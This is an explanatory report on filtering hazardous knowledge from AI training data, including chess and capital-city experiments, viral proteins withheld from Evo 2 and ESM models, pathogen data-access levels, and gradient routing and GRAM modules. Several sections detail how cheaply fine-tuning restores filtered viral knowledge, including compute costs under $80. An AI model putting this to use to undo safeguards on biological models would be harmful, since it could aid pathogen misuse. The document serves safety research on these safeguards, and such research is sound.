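Marosi and Antal describe the delay with a formula in which f is the share of examples kept and t is the support from other data, measured against what the skill's own examples add. They start by assuming that a model's odds of choosing a legal reply are a weighted average of two extremes:

odds with share f = f × odds with all examples + (1 − f) × odds with none

The odds with no examples, divided by the odds with all of them, equal t/(1 + t). Dividing the whole equation by the odds with all examples therefore gives

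effective supervision = (f + t)/(1 + t)

This is the fraction of the fully trained model's odds that the filtered model reaches. In the chess models, t fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.015 later. With 10 per cent of the examples, effective supervision therefore falls from about 0.22 (0.25/1.15) to about 0.11 (0.115/1.015).

Suppose that, on a particular board, a fully trained model's odds of choosing a legal reply rise from 4 to 1 to 60 to 1 over this period. The formula then gives the following:

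| Examples kept | Early effective supervision | Early chance of a legal reply | Later effective supervision | Later chance of a legal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 80% | 1 | 98% |
| 10 per cent | 0.22 | 47% | 0.11 | 87% |
| None | 0.13 | 34% | 0.015 | 47% |

Every model improves, but the fully trained one learns more from its examples as it gets better, so its odds of a legal reply rise faster. The model with 10 per cent of the examples goes from about a fifth of the full model's odds to about a ninth. Its chance of a legal reply still rises a great deal, and the gap in percentage points narrows. A widening gap in odds or loss therefore does not mean that a filtered model is becoming less capable. If its developer keeps training it on allowed data, it may become more useful to an attacker even while it falls further behind the full version by those measures.

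The formula fits some skills much better than others. Without adjustment, it predicted the odds of 15 small chess models to within about 4 per cent and the odds for capital cities at 7 billion parameters to within about 15 per cent. For six skills in other domains, the typical error ranged from about 30 per cent to more than a factor of five, and the researchers had to fit extra parameters.

### How quickly a withheld skill returns

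Marosi and Antal next put the withheld examples back and measured how much more training the model needed to reach a set level. The chess models furthest along in training needed between 0.10 and 0.78 per cent of the tokens that a new model of the same size would need. Including 50 preparatory steps, which contained none of the returned examples, raises the share to between 3.1 and 7.5 per cent.

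The researchers tested whether the models were simply fast learners by using a control rule of equal difficulty. They used a fixed scramble to replace each move that escapes check with another move as the correct answer. A new model needed almost exactly as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one, but the models that already played chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much for the scrambled rule as for the real one. General learning speed therefore cannot fully explain why these models needed less data than the new model to learn the real rule, and they must already have learned part of it.

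Filtering out capital cities gave a similar result in two runs at 7 billion parameters. The table shows how many training tokens the model needed to learn the capitals after they were restored to the data, and that number as a share of the tokens needed by a model trained on them from the start.

| Tokens seen before the return | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 254 million (15%) | 363 million (22%) |
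| 2.1 billion | 183 million (11%) | 200 million (12%) |
| 3.4 billion | 30 million (1.8%) | 18 million (1.1%) |

The percentages fell because the model needed less data, since the baseline stayed the same within each run. When the researchers assigned each capital to the wrong country, the most advanced model needed 12 times as many tokens as it did for the real pairs, while a new model needed 1.3 times as many. But the real capitals stayed in the text as context throughout, so this experiment resembles loss masking more than removing documents.

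Across chess, molecules and web text, one rough formula describes the cost once the model has made enough general progress:

share of the original cost ≈ 10^(−0.53 + 0.97x)

Here x is how far, in log odds, the attacker's target lies above the level that an ordinary model with the same background loss has already reached. It is zero if the ordinary model is at the target and negative if the model is beyond it. The formula gives about 30 per cent at x = 0, 3 per cent at −1 and 0.3 per cent at −2. In separate fits, the figure falls tenfold per unit for chess and web text but only fourfold for molecules.

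Among filtered models that scored near the bottom of the test, the score predicted which of two would be easier to restore only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The distance x predicted this 85 per cent of the time, but measuring it requires a comparison model trained on the withheld material. A developer that tests only the filtered models could therefore see the same low score on two of them and not notice that one is far easier to restore.

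Filtering still lasted longer than unlearning. In chess, models that had never trained on the replies needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had learned and then unlearned it, even when both started from the same score. Small leaks weakened the filter, though. Models trained on 3 per cent of the examples needed only a quarter as much further training to learn the skill as models trained on none.

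In small chess models, the researchers could also transfer the skill without further training. They saved the weight change caused by the returned examples and added it to later versions from the same training run. This raised the probability the models gave to legal replies from about 35 to about 61 per cent. The change did not help models from another run. If this also works in large models, someone could restore the removed knowledge in one reduced version and share a file that restores it in the developer's later updates.

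### A programming language filtered from a larger model

The test closest to *Deep Ignorance* concerned Rust, a programming language. Marosi and Antal filtered documents about Rust out of the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model, leaving about 3 per cent of the Rust content. The model predicted Rust terms correctly 52 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a model trained on unfiltered text.

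With further training on ordinary unfiltered text, the filtered model closed half the accuracy gap after 9.4 million tokens, 2.1 per cent of the 450 million that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Only about one token in 450 was Rust, so this took roughly 21,000 more tokens of Rust. But the filter had already let through about 259,000. Counting those, the filtered model had seen 28 per cent as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at the same accuracy.

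The ability to write working programs took longer to recover. On 212 programming tasks, 18 per cent of the filtered model's programs compiled, compared with 45 per cent of the unfiltered model's. After 63 million tokens, the filtered model had regained more than three quarters of its lost accuracy on Rust terms, but still only 17 per cent of its programs compiled. The rate reached 37 per cent after 500 million tokens, close to the unfiltered model's 41 per cent at that point. A multiple-choice virology test might similarly show a recovery well before a model could help with laboratory work.

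Larger models did not recover filtered subjects more easily in every test. Marosi and Antal also removed Rust, astronomy or Chinese from models with 20 to 300 million parameters. Eleven of the twelve models closed half the gap with between 1.9 and 7.5 per cent of the original data, and the share did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The evidence that recovery gets easier comes mainly from tests of single skills at successive points in training.

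### Percentages, tokens and computing

Both trends that Rathi and Radford reported follow from these results. As models improve, the help from other data becomes small compared with what the missing examples would add, so a model trained from scratch on filtered text falls further behind an unfiltered one. A better model also has more to build on when somebody supplies the missing examples, so it needs fewer of them to catch up.

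The percentages in the two studies measure different things. Rathi and Radford report the attacker's fine-tuning as a share of all pretraining. That share can fall just because the developer used more text, even if the attacker still needs the same number of papers. Marosi and Antal compare the tokens needed to restore a skill with the tokens needed to learn it from the start, which better indicates what the model has already learned.

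The effort needed to restore a skill depends on tokens and computing, which neither percentage measures. In one set of chess experiments, the most advanced model with 9.7 million parameters needed about 930,000 tokens to regain the skill, while one with 64 million needed about 280,000. But each token takes more than six times as much computing in the larger model, so the total computing roughly doubled. An attacker with plenty of computing but few suitable texts would find the skill easier to restore in the larger model. That is a problem for open release, because O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable data to be the attacker's main obstacle.

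Marosi and Antal contrast their Rust result with *Deep Ignorance*. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* resisted fine-tuning on 0.055 per cent as many tokens as pretraining, while Rust ability returned within 13 per cent. But counting only tokens about the filtered subject, the biology filter withstood far more training. It resisted about 300 million tokens, all on the subject, while the 500 million tokens that restored most of the Rust ability contained only about 1.1 million tokens of Rust. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but detailed scientific facts may take far more text to teach than the patterns of a programming language.

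Being able to restore filtered knowledge with little compute is an advantage for a custodian that needs a full version of the model. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, and that starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through made it about ten times less effective. They infer that a developer could add the missing material to a finished model fairly efficiently, and suggest that this could produce both a reduced and a full version without pretraining twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) instead describes a method that gives each restricted subject its own removable modules during a single training run.

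### Models at the frontier

The largest models in these experiments are small and lightly trained by current standards. Marosi and Antal's two main 7-billion-parameter models were trained on 3.4 and 3.9 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter. Training them took less than half as much computing as training Rathi and Radford's largest model, which has about a quarter as many parameters. *Deep Ignorance* trained models of about the same size as Marosi and Antal's on more than a hundred times as many tokens.

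The cost formula held up reasonably well when Marosi and Antal applied it to much larger models than the ones they had fitted it to. For capital cities at 7 billion parameters, the measured values were between 0.28 and 1.45 times the predicted ones. If the trend continued, a frontier model could regain a withheld skill from very few examples. But nobody has tested the formula on a frontier-sized model or on hazardous knowledge, and Maiwald and colleagues have measured recovery only in protein models.

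Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that filtering may stop improving as models grow. A very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that slip past the filter, or from a handful of examples found with a search tool. They call this possible reversal "U-shaped" scaling and recommend experiments beyond 7 billion parameters. They expect filtering to help even then, because a model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which gives monitoring systems more to detect. This monitoring benefit lasts only while the model stays on its developer's computers.

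Labelling is another obstacle. Rathi and Radford relied on models far more capable than the ones they trained to label their data, but a company building the most capable model in the world has no stronger one to use. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to the labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Deleting more text compensated for a poor classifier in larger models, but it also lowered performance on other subjects. In a further test, a larger token classifier trained on the labels of a much weaker one became more accurate than the weaker one, whereas a larger document classifier became less accurate.

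## Viral data withheld from protein models

Labelling training data is much easier when an AI model learns from proteins or DNA instead of text, because public databases already record which organism each sequence came from. A developer can limit a model's knowledge of viruses by leaving out the viral entries. The developers of two well-known open models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have done so. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues published a detailed test of how much this kind of filter removes and how hard it is to undo.

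### How biological models work and what two of them left out

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the twenty kinds. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings. ESM-2, a family of open models from Meta, learned to fill in hidden letters using the rest of the string. To do this well, a model must learn which amino acids go together, which depends on how proteins fold and what they do. Biologists use such models to predict whether a mutation will damage a protein and to design new proteins. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes a fluorescent protein, designed with the company's model, whose sequence is only 58 per cent similar to that of the closest known fluorescent protein.

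Genome language models do much the same with DNA, which has only four letters. The best known is Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, the chipmaker Nvidia and several universities. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), its training data contained 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. Evo 2 can predict the effect of a genetic change and write new stretches of DNA.

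Developers usually release these models with open weights. The models are smaller than the leading chatbots, so other laboratories can easily run and adapt them to the proteins they study. Many biologists also favor openness on principle. In *Evo 2*, a post marking one year since the model's release, Arc Institute calls it the largest fully open biological AI model of its time and credits open, collaborative science for its success.

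Evo 2's developers worried that an open model could help someone design a dangerous virus. They excluded from its training data the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. EvolutionaryScale took similar precautions with ESM3-open, the downloadable version of its model. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed viral data and some proteins belonging to organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered harmful keywords out of the part of the model that describes what a protein does. In the company's tests, the model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly any worse with other proteins.

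A model that remains good at modeling other proteins can still be inadequate for legitimate work with viruses. Oliver Crook, a co-author of the study by Maiwald and colleagues, told The New York Times (2026) that a lot of science uses viruses as technology. For example, doctors treat some genetic disorders with viruses that carry genes into a patient's cells. A gene therapy laboratory might therefore need the full version of the model as much as a vaccine laboratory would.

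### Evo 2 after training on the missing viruses

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could restore what Evo 2's developers had left out. They fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans, and a control copy on bacteriophages. They withheld their code and some details of their methods because of the risk of misuse.

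The first measurement was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters a model is choosing between. Guessing randomly among DNA's four letters gives a perplexity of 4. On 12 human viruses that none of the copies had trained on, the median was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control copy and 3.55 for the copy trained on human viruses. With so few genomes, the difference between the two copies was not statistically significant, and all three models were close to guessing. The copy trained on human viruses reached 2.16 on the genomes it had trained on, so most of what it learned did not carry over to other viruses.

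In the other test, the models had to pick out mutations that help SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, evade the immune system. None of the copies had been trained on a SARS-CoV-2 genome. The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked a random escape mutation above a random mutation of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5. The original model and the control copy did no better than guessing, and the copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59. A tool built for this task scored 0.8. That tool is the better choice for this task, but Black and colleagues point out that a single fine-tuned genome model might be useful for many tasks they did not test.

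The result is hard to interpret without a version of Evo 2 trained on all the viral genomes. If that model also scored 0.59, fine-tuning would have restored all the performance lost to filtering, but if it scored 0.75, only about a third would have been restored. To save computing, Black and colleagues had also cut the amount of DNA the model processes at once from a million letters to 4,096. This may have damaged the model, and some of the improvement in perplexity may have come from repairing that damage.

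*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) compared Evo 2's predictions with laboratory measurements of how well mutated viral proteins work. Fine-tuning on viral genomes raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of ESM-2, whose training data included viruses. Even without fine-tuning, a simple classifier using Evo 2's activations could predict the effects of mutations about as well as ESM-2. But ESM-2 takes protein sequences as input and has a different design, so its score does not show how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

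### Matched models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters

Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison by pretraining their own models. They used the ESM-2 design in five sizes and a public database of almost 50 million entries, each representing a group of similar proteins. They made four versions of this data with progressively broader filters, each removing everything the previous one removed.

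| Filter | What it removes | Entries removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

Tier 0 includes non-viral proteins similar to viral ones because many organisms carry genes that resemble viral genes, and a model could learn about viruses from those. It removes more than four non-viral entries for every viral one. Two narrower tiers, pathogens on official control lists and influenza A, were used only to sort the test proteins. Sorting the viruses took little manual work. Maiwald and colleagues added nine listed groups, deleted one false match and added three viruses whose database entries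 did not record that they infect humans.

The researchers trained every model on about 315 billion tokens, each an amino acid or a special marker. They trained the four smaller sizes on the unfiltered data and all four filtered versions. To save money, they trained the largest size only on the unfiltered, tier 0 and tier 1 data.

They then gave the models three tasks. The first was the one the models had trained on, predicting a hidden amino acid from the rest of the protein:

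loss = −average of log p(correct amino acid | rest of the protein)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

The second task was to predict how mutations affect a protein. The researchers hid the amino acid that the mutation changes and compared the model's probabilities for the two versions:

score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

A very negative score means that the model rates the mutation as unnatural, and such mutations are often harmful. For each of 217 laboratory experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins, the researchers compared the model's ranking of the mutations with the measured ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

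The third task tested whether the filter also affects what the model represents internally. A simple classifier used the model's attention patterns to predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch when the protein folds.

### What the filter removed

The table shows how the tier 1 models differed from unfiltered models of the same size on viral proteins. The loss is in nats.

| Parameters | Rise in loss | Change in correlation for mutations | Change in precision for contacts |
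|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | no material loss |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | no material loss |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 points |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 points |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 points |

A rise of 0.173 nats means the filtered model typically gives the correct amino acid 16 per cent less probability than the unfiltered one. With the tier 0 filter, the reduction is about 23 per cent at 3 billion parameters. The changes for mutations are statistically significant only in the two largest models.

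Filtering out viral data hardly changed the models' performance on other proteins. At every model size, the filtered model's loss on non-viral proteins was within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for mutations in non-viral proteins rose by 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it. For viral proteins, it rose by 0.196 without the filter but only 0.071 with it. The two largest filtered models predicted contacts in non-viral proteins slightly better than the unfiltered ones. By these measures, the filter is more selective than most of the methods tested on text models, probably because training on viral proteins does little to improve a model's predictions for other proteins.

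The filter held larger models back more, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments with medical text. The gap was still widening when training stopped at 150,000 steps, less than a third as many as Meta used for ESM-2, so longer training might have increased the effect.

### Most of the loss came from retroviruses

The effect varied widely between virus families. In the tier 1 model with 3 billion parameters, about 77.5 per cent of the total rise in loss came from Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV. The next family accounted for less than 7 per cent. The exact share depends on the choice of test proteins, since retroviruses made up 18 per cent of the viral test set but only about 3 per cent of the viral proteins that the filter removed. In the mutation tests, the six experiments on retroviruses accounted for more than half of the average fall in performance across all 31. Retroviruses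 were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the filter had reduced performance on these tests.

The filter had much less effect on viruses on government control lists than on other human-infecting viruses. At 650 million parameters, the loss rose by 0.361 nats (a 30 per cent fall in the probability of the correct amino acid) for the unlisted viruses, a group that consists largely of retroviruses. It rose by 0.070 nats (a 7 per cent fall) for the listed pathogens other than influenza A, and by 0.008 nats (a fall of less than 1 per cent) for influenza A.

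Filtering can only remove skill that the model would otherwise have gained. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses much better than any other viral family, and in the larger models, the families with the best unfiltered scores tended to lose the most from filtering. The unfiltered model appears to have gained very little from the viral data on influenza A. ESM-2 models are relatively poor at viral proteins, so filtering might remove more skill from a better model. But the influenza A result does not show that filtering protects against misuse of that virus, and a regulator who saw only the average would get too favourable an impression of filtering.

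At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter, which removed only human-infecting families, raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. Tier 0 removed 42 times as many entries but raised it by only 0.161 nats. Nearly half of the extra rise came from human-infecting viruses that are not on the control lists, so Tier 0 weakens the model further on those viruses. About half came from unclassified viruses and those that infect other organisms, which makes the model less useful to researchers who study viruses of bacteria or plants.

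### Recovery for less than 80 dollars

To measure how durable the filtering was, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins that tier 1 had removed. They counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much computing the tier 0 models needed to recover on the first task. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The table gives ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

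| Parameters | Computing in exaFLOPs | H100-hours | Cost | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.24–0.36 | $1–1.50 | 0.08–0.13% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 3.4–3.8 | $14–15 | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 12–20 | $47–79 | 0.25–0.42% |

The H100, a common AI processor, can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second. Maiwald and colleagues assumed that fine-tuning would use 34 per cent of this, or about 1.2 exaFLOPs an hour. Fine-tuning the largest model would then take 12 to 20 hours at $4 an hour. Pretraining it would cost about $19,000 at the same rate, so restoring the missing knowledge would cost less than 0.5 per cent as much. The two smallest models had already recovered by the first test.

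These prices are for the group on which performance recovered slowest, bacteriophages and viruses that biologists have not classified. At 650 million parameters, recovery on the listed pathogens took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, about a third as much as for that group. Performance on the human-infecting group, which the filter had damaged by far the most, had recovered by the first test. The ability to predict mutations also recovered sooner, taking 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or $16 to $23, at 3 billion parameters.

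Larger models needed more viral data to recover, which gives some hope that recovery could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need less, because they learn more from each step. They did learn faster, but the filter had also left them further behind, and this outweighed the faster learning. The share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery therefore rose with size. It fell with size in Rathi and Radford's GPT-2-style models, but their larger models also trained on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount of data.

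The rise in the token share is clear only up to 650 million parameters. The ranges for the two largest models overlap, so the larger one may have needed no more viral data than the smaller. The larger model uses 4.1 times as much computing per token, which could explain the whole difference in price. If so, the trend would do little to stop an attacker who can afford computing but struggles to find data.

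### How complete the recovery was

A model could match the unfiltered one on a few averages and still be less useful in practice, so Maiwald and colleagues trained three models with 3 billion parameters (unfiltered, filtered and recovered) on the results of laboratory experiments, much as a research group might. On viral experiments that the models had not trained on, the recovered model came within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's correlation, while the filtered model fell 0.063 short of it. Recovery was less even across individual experiments, where the largest remaining shortfall was 0.136. Fine-tuning on viruses also made the models slightly worse at other proteins, adding 0.011 to 0.026 nats to the loss at 650 million parameters.

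Training the filtered model only on experiments with non-viral proteins restored some of its lost skill on viral ones. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model as it was before this training. On a separate set of 16 viral experiments, the same training closed 33 per cent of the gap. A company that adapts a filtered model to predict mutations in industrial enzymes could therefore unintentionally improve the model's predictions for viruses.

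This differs from what O'Brien and colleagues found with filtered text models, whose biology scores did not change after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. The results probably differ because predicting the effects of mutations is partly a general skill, whereas the biology questions required particular facts. Training on the non-viral experiments also improved the unfiltered model, which still scored 0.091 higher than the filtered one after the same training.

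### How far the result extends

Because pretraining is expensive, Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and data, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance. They also tested only one model design. Some newer protein models look up related sequences in a database as they run, and filtering the training data might limit those models less. An attacker might also find a cheaper way to recover the capability than the one they tried.

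The cost does not include finding and preparing the data. This is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public, but it would be misleading for subjects where the data are secret or scattered. The cost also excludes the attacker's labour and skill, though AI is making skill less of a constraint. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, one way language models add to the risk is by helping people remove safeguards from open biological models. The paper concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not stop them when both the data and the weights are public.

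The study shows that fine-tuning restores what filtering removes, but its tests do not measure how dangerous the restored model is. Predicting a hidden amino acid more accurately is very different from producing a working pathogen, and no benchmark yet connects the two for models of this kind. Even the unfiltered model with 3 billion parameters ranked mutations in viral proteins rather poorly, with a correlation of about 0.26 on the 18 viral experiments reserved for testing.

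An attacker doesn't need to restore what filtering removed from ESM-2, because the original models, trained on data that included viral proteins, have been free to download for years. *From single-sequences to evolutionary trajectories*, which used ESM-2 to study how SARS-CoV-2 evolves, notes that the virus's spike protein was among the training sequences. A custodian could not now gain exclusive control of these original models. Filtering matters for future models that are much better with viruses than ESM-2, provided that all their developers apply it.

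### Controlling the data

An attacker needs both a model and viral data to undo the filter. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that, if models circulate freely, governments could restrict the data instead. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, the models with 650 million parameters became worse mainly at those families. Most of the apparent damage to other families was in those with few test proteins, where the estimates were unreliable. A model seems to need data on a family to predict its proteins well, so withholding new data on a few dangerous families might limit what models learn about them without affecting research on the rest.

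Results on Evo 2 suggest that a restriction on viral data would have to cover at least a whole genus, a group of closely related species. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all but one species in a genus, its perplexity on the missing species soon fell to the level of harmless DNA from its original training data. Withholding data on a single dangerous species while data on its close relatives remained public would therefore achieve very little. The model improved much less when they held back a whole genus and trained it on the rest of the family. In one family, perplexity on the missing genus fell by about 20 per cent but stayed above the level for harmless DNA, and in the other it did not fall significantly. Restricting a whole genus would mean withholding data on many viruses that are of no use as weapons.

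The case is weaker for predicting mutations. When Maiwald and colleagues made their filtered models larger, the models still improved about a third as much as the unfiltered ones did, and training on non-viral experiments improved them further. Restricting viral data would slow progress in this skill but not prevent it.

### Five levels of pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes how such restrictions could work. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from the data. These levels are unrelated to the similarly named safety levels for laboratories. Several researchers worked on both this paper and the study by Black and colleagues, and Maiwald and Crook worked on all three papers.

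| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
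| 3 | What makes viruses from families that infect humans transmissible, virulent or resistant to immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular use |
| 4 | Which variants of viruses with pandemic potential in humans are more dangerous than the known natural forms | Users who have passed screening in advance |

Data at the two highest levels would stay in trusted research environments, which are secure computing systems where researchers bring their programs to the data. Only results that pass a check can leave. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. If somebody trained a model on the most hazardous data inside such an environment, the operator would not release the weights. The operator would then hold full versions of models as well as data, which is close to the custodian's role.

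The proposal does not assign the data to a single holder. In the United States, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and Congress would pay public or private organisations to build a shared environment that small laboratories could afford to use. Scientists would classify their own experiments before collecting any data, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants. They would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, because rapid sharing then does more good than harm.

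Bloomfield and colleagues apply these controls only to newly created data, because they want to secure dangerous datasets before AI developers can get them. Sequences that are already public have been copied around the world, so no board could recall them. Relatively few organisations produce new measurements of how mutations affect a virus, because the work requires expertise and expensive laboratory work. They argue that if these data are secure, developers could release more models openly, since an attacker would lack the data to fine-tune them.

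That argument depends on laboratory measurements adding much more to a model's dangerous abilities than sequences do. Bloomfield and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. The ESM-2 experiments give some reason to doubt it. Those models trained only on sequences, yet adding viral sequences clearly improved their predictions of mutations' effects. Such sequences belong to level 1, which has the lightest restrictions, and most existing ones are public. If larger models can learn even more from them, controls on new measurements would not cover the most useful data. Bloomfield and colleagues say they would then have to revise the levels.

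The definitions also need to be more precise before anyone could enforce them. Bloomfield and colleagues consider existing US research rules too vague because they require scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. But their own levels use the same phrase for what a model might learn from data. They expect the board to replace it with precise lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Other countries with large biology sectors would have to adopt similar rules, since a single laboratory that publishes its measurements makes them available to everyone.

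## Getting a full and a reduced model from one training run

If a developer filters its training data, the most direct way to give a custodian a full version of the model is to pretrain a second model on the unfiltered data. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes this as prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train one model on all the data while concentrating the hazardous knowledge in a part of the network that the developer can remove. The whole network is the full model, and the network without that part is the reduced model.

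### Choosing which weights learn from which text

Ordinary training adjusts nearly all the weights after every batch of text, so what a model learns about virology spreads through the network. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed restricting these adjustments. Training calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how to change the weight to reduce the prediction error. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the text, where 0 blocks a change and 1 lets it through. For virology text, the mask might block changes everywhere except in a few chosen neurons. The model still uses all its weights to predict the text, but only those neurons learn from it.

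Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "genome" and "vaccine", and directed what the model learned from them into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first raised the loss more on educational web pages (by 1.94 nats) than on biology papers from the WMDP forget set (by 1.69). The researchers repaired the model with 32 training steps on web pages, then trained it on two of the papers, as an attacker might. After that, the loss on the biology papers was still 0.18 nats higher than before the deletion, while the loss on web pages was only 0.03 higher.

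Twenty words cover very little of virology, yet the loss rose almost as much on the other words in the papers. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption, in which neurons that learn from labelled virology text also become useful for predicting unlabelled virology text. These neurons already reduce the error on that text, so the rest of the network has less to learn from it.

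Absorption matters when labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees from a small model trained on children's stories. When only some of these stories had labels, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. When all of them had labels, filtering held up best against retraining, and gradient routing matched RMU only after the researchers adjusted for the general damage it had done.

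Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and tested it on biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. While training on some of the other articles, they switched this part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After they deleted the part, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to the level of an ordinary one. An RMU model needed 13 million, and two filtered models needed 85 and 92 million. The method reduced general ability by about as much as a 5 per cent cut in training compute would.

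Shilov and colleagues also measured how much unlabelled text leaks into the rest of the network. In a smaller model from which Spanish was to be removed, the remaining weights learned about as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. They note that a single run of this kind produces both a version for trusted users and a safer one for everyone else.

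### How GRAM works

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, developed the idea further with Anthropic. They published their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* in July 2026.

In each layer, beside the large block of neurons that stores much of the model's factual knowledge, GRAM places one small module for each subject that the developer may want to remove. With four subjects, the output at this point in the layer is

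output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + m₃ × module₃(h) + m₄ × module₄(h)

Here h is the incoming activations, core is the large block, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

The model predicts each batch of virology text with the core and the virology module together. The module always learns from the batch. The core, which here includes all the other shared weights, learns from it only with a set probability, which was one half in the main experiment. The core therefore did learn from many virology papers, but always with the module there to absorb part of the material.

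Every batch of general text trains the core. One time in five, it also trains a randomly chosen module, which is switched on for that batch. Without this step, the modules would never be trained on general text, and switching one on would make the core perform worse. If a module were on for every batch, the core would come to depend on it and perform badly after its removal.

The developer makes the reduced version by deleting the virology module from every layer. A small model that the team trained on children's stories shows the effect. One story began with a boy called Samuel hearing a strange whirring noise outside his home. The model had him find a small glowing alien when its module for alien stories was in place, and see tiny robots working in the fields when that module was deleted.

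### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure how well a model predicts text on a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on all the data:

compute ratio = training steps after which the ordinary model reached the same loss ÷ training steps in the ordinary model's whole run

A ratio of 1 means that the tested model is as good as the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 means that it is as good as the ordinary model was halfway through training. To find the number of steps, the team fitted a curve to the ordinary model's loss during training:

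loss after s steps = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

The values A, s₀ and α differ by subject. The ratio resembles the reciprocal of Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown, except that it compares the tested model with earlier stages of one model instead of with smaller models.

In the story model, four of 48 topics had their own modules. With only the alien module on, GRAM had a ratio of 0.99 on alien stories and 0.61 on stories about a deadline. A model trained without the deadline stories had a ratio of 0.65 on them. Both models had evidently learned a good deal about deadline stories from stories on other topics.

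A ratio of 0.61 can correspond to a small difference in loss, because loss falls slowly late in training. If α were 0.1 and s₀ were negligible, the loss would be about 5 per cent higher than the ordinary model's. The ratio is therefore good for comparing methods, but a custodian cannot use it to determine whether the reduced version can still answer a dangerous question.

The table shows the average ratios for the story model. The last column gives the ratio on removed topics after the researchers fine-tuned the model on a small sample of stories on those topics. For the third row, they took a finished model that had never seen any of the four topics and trained a small add-on for each one.

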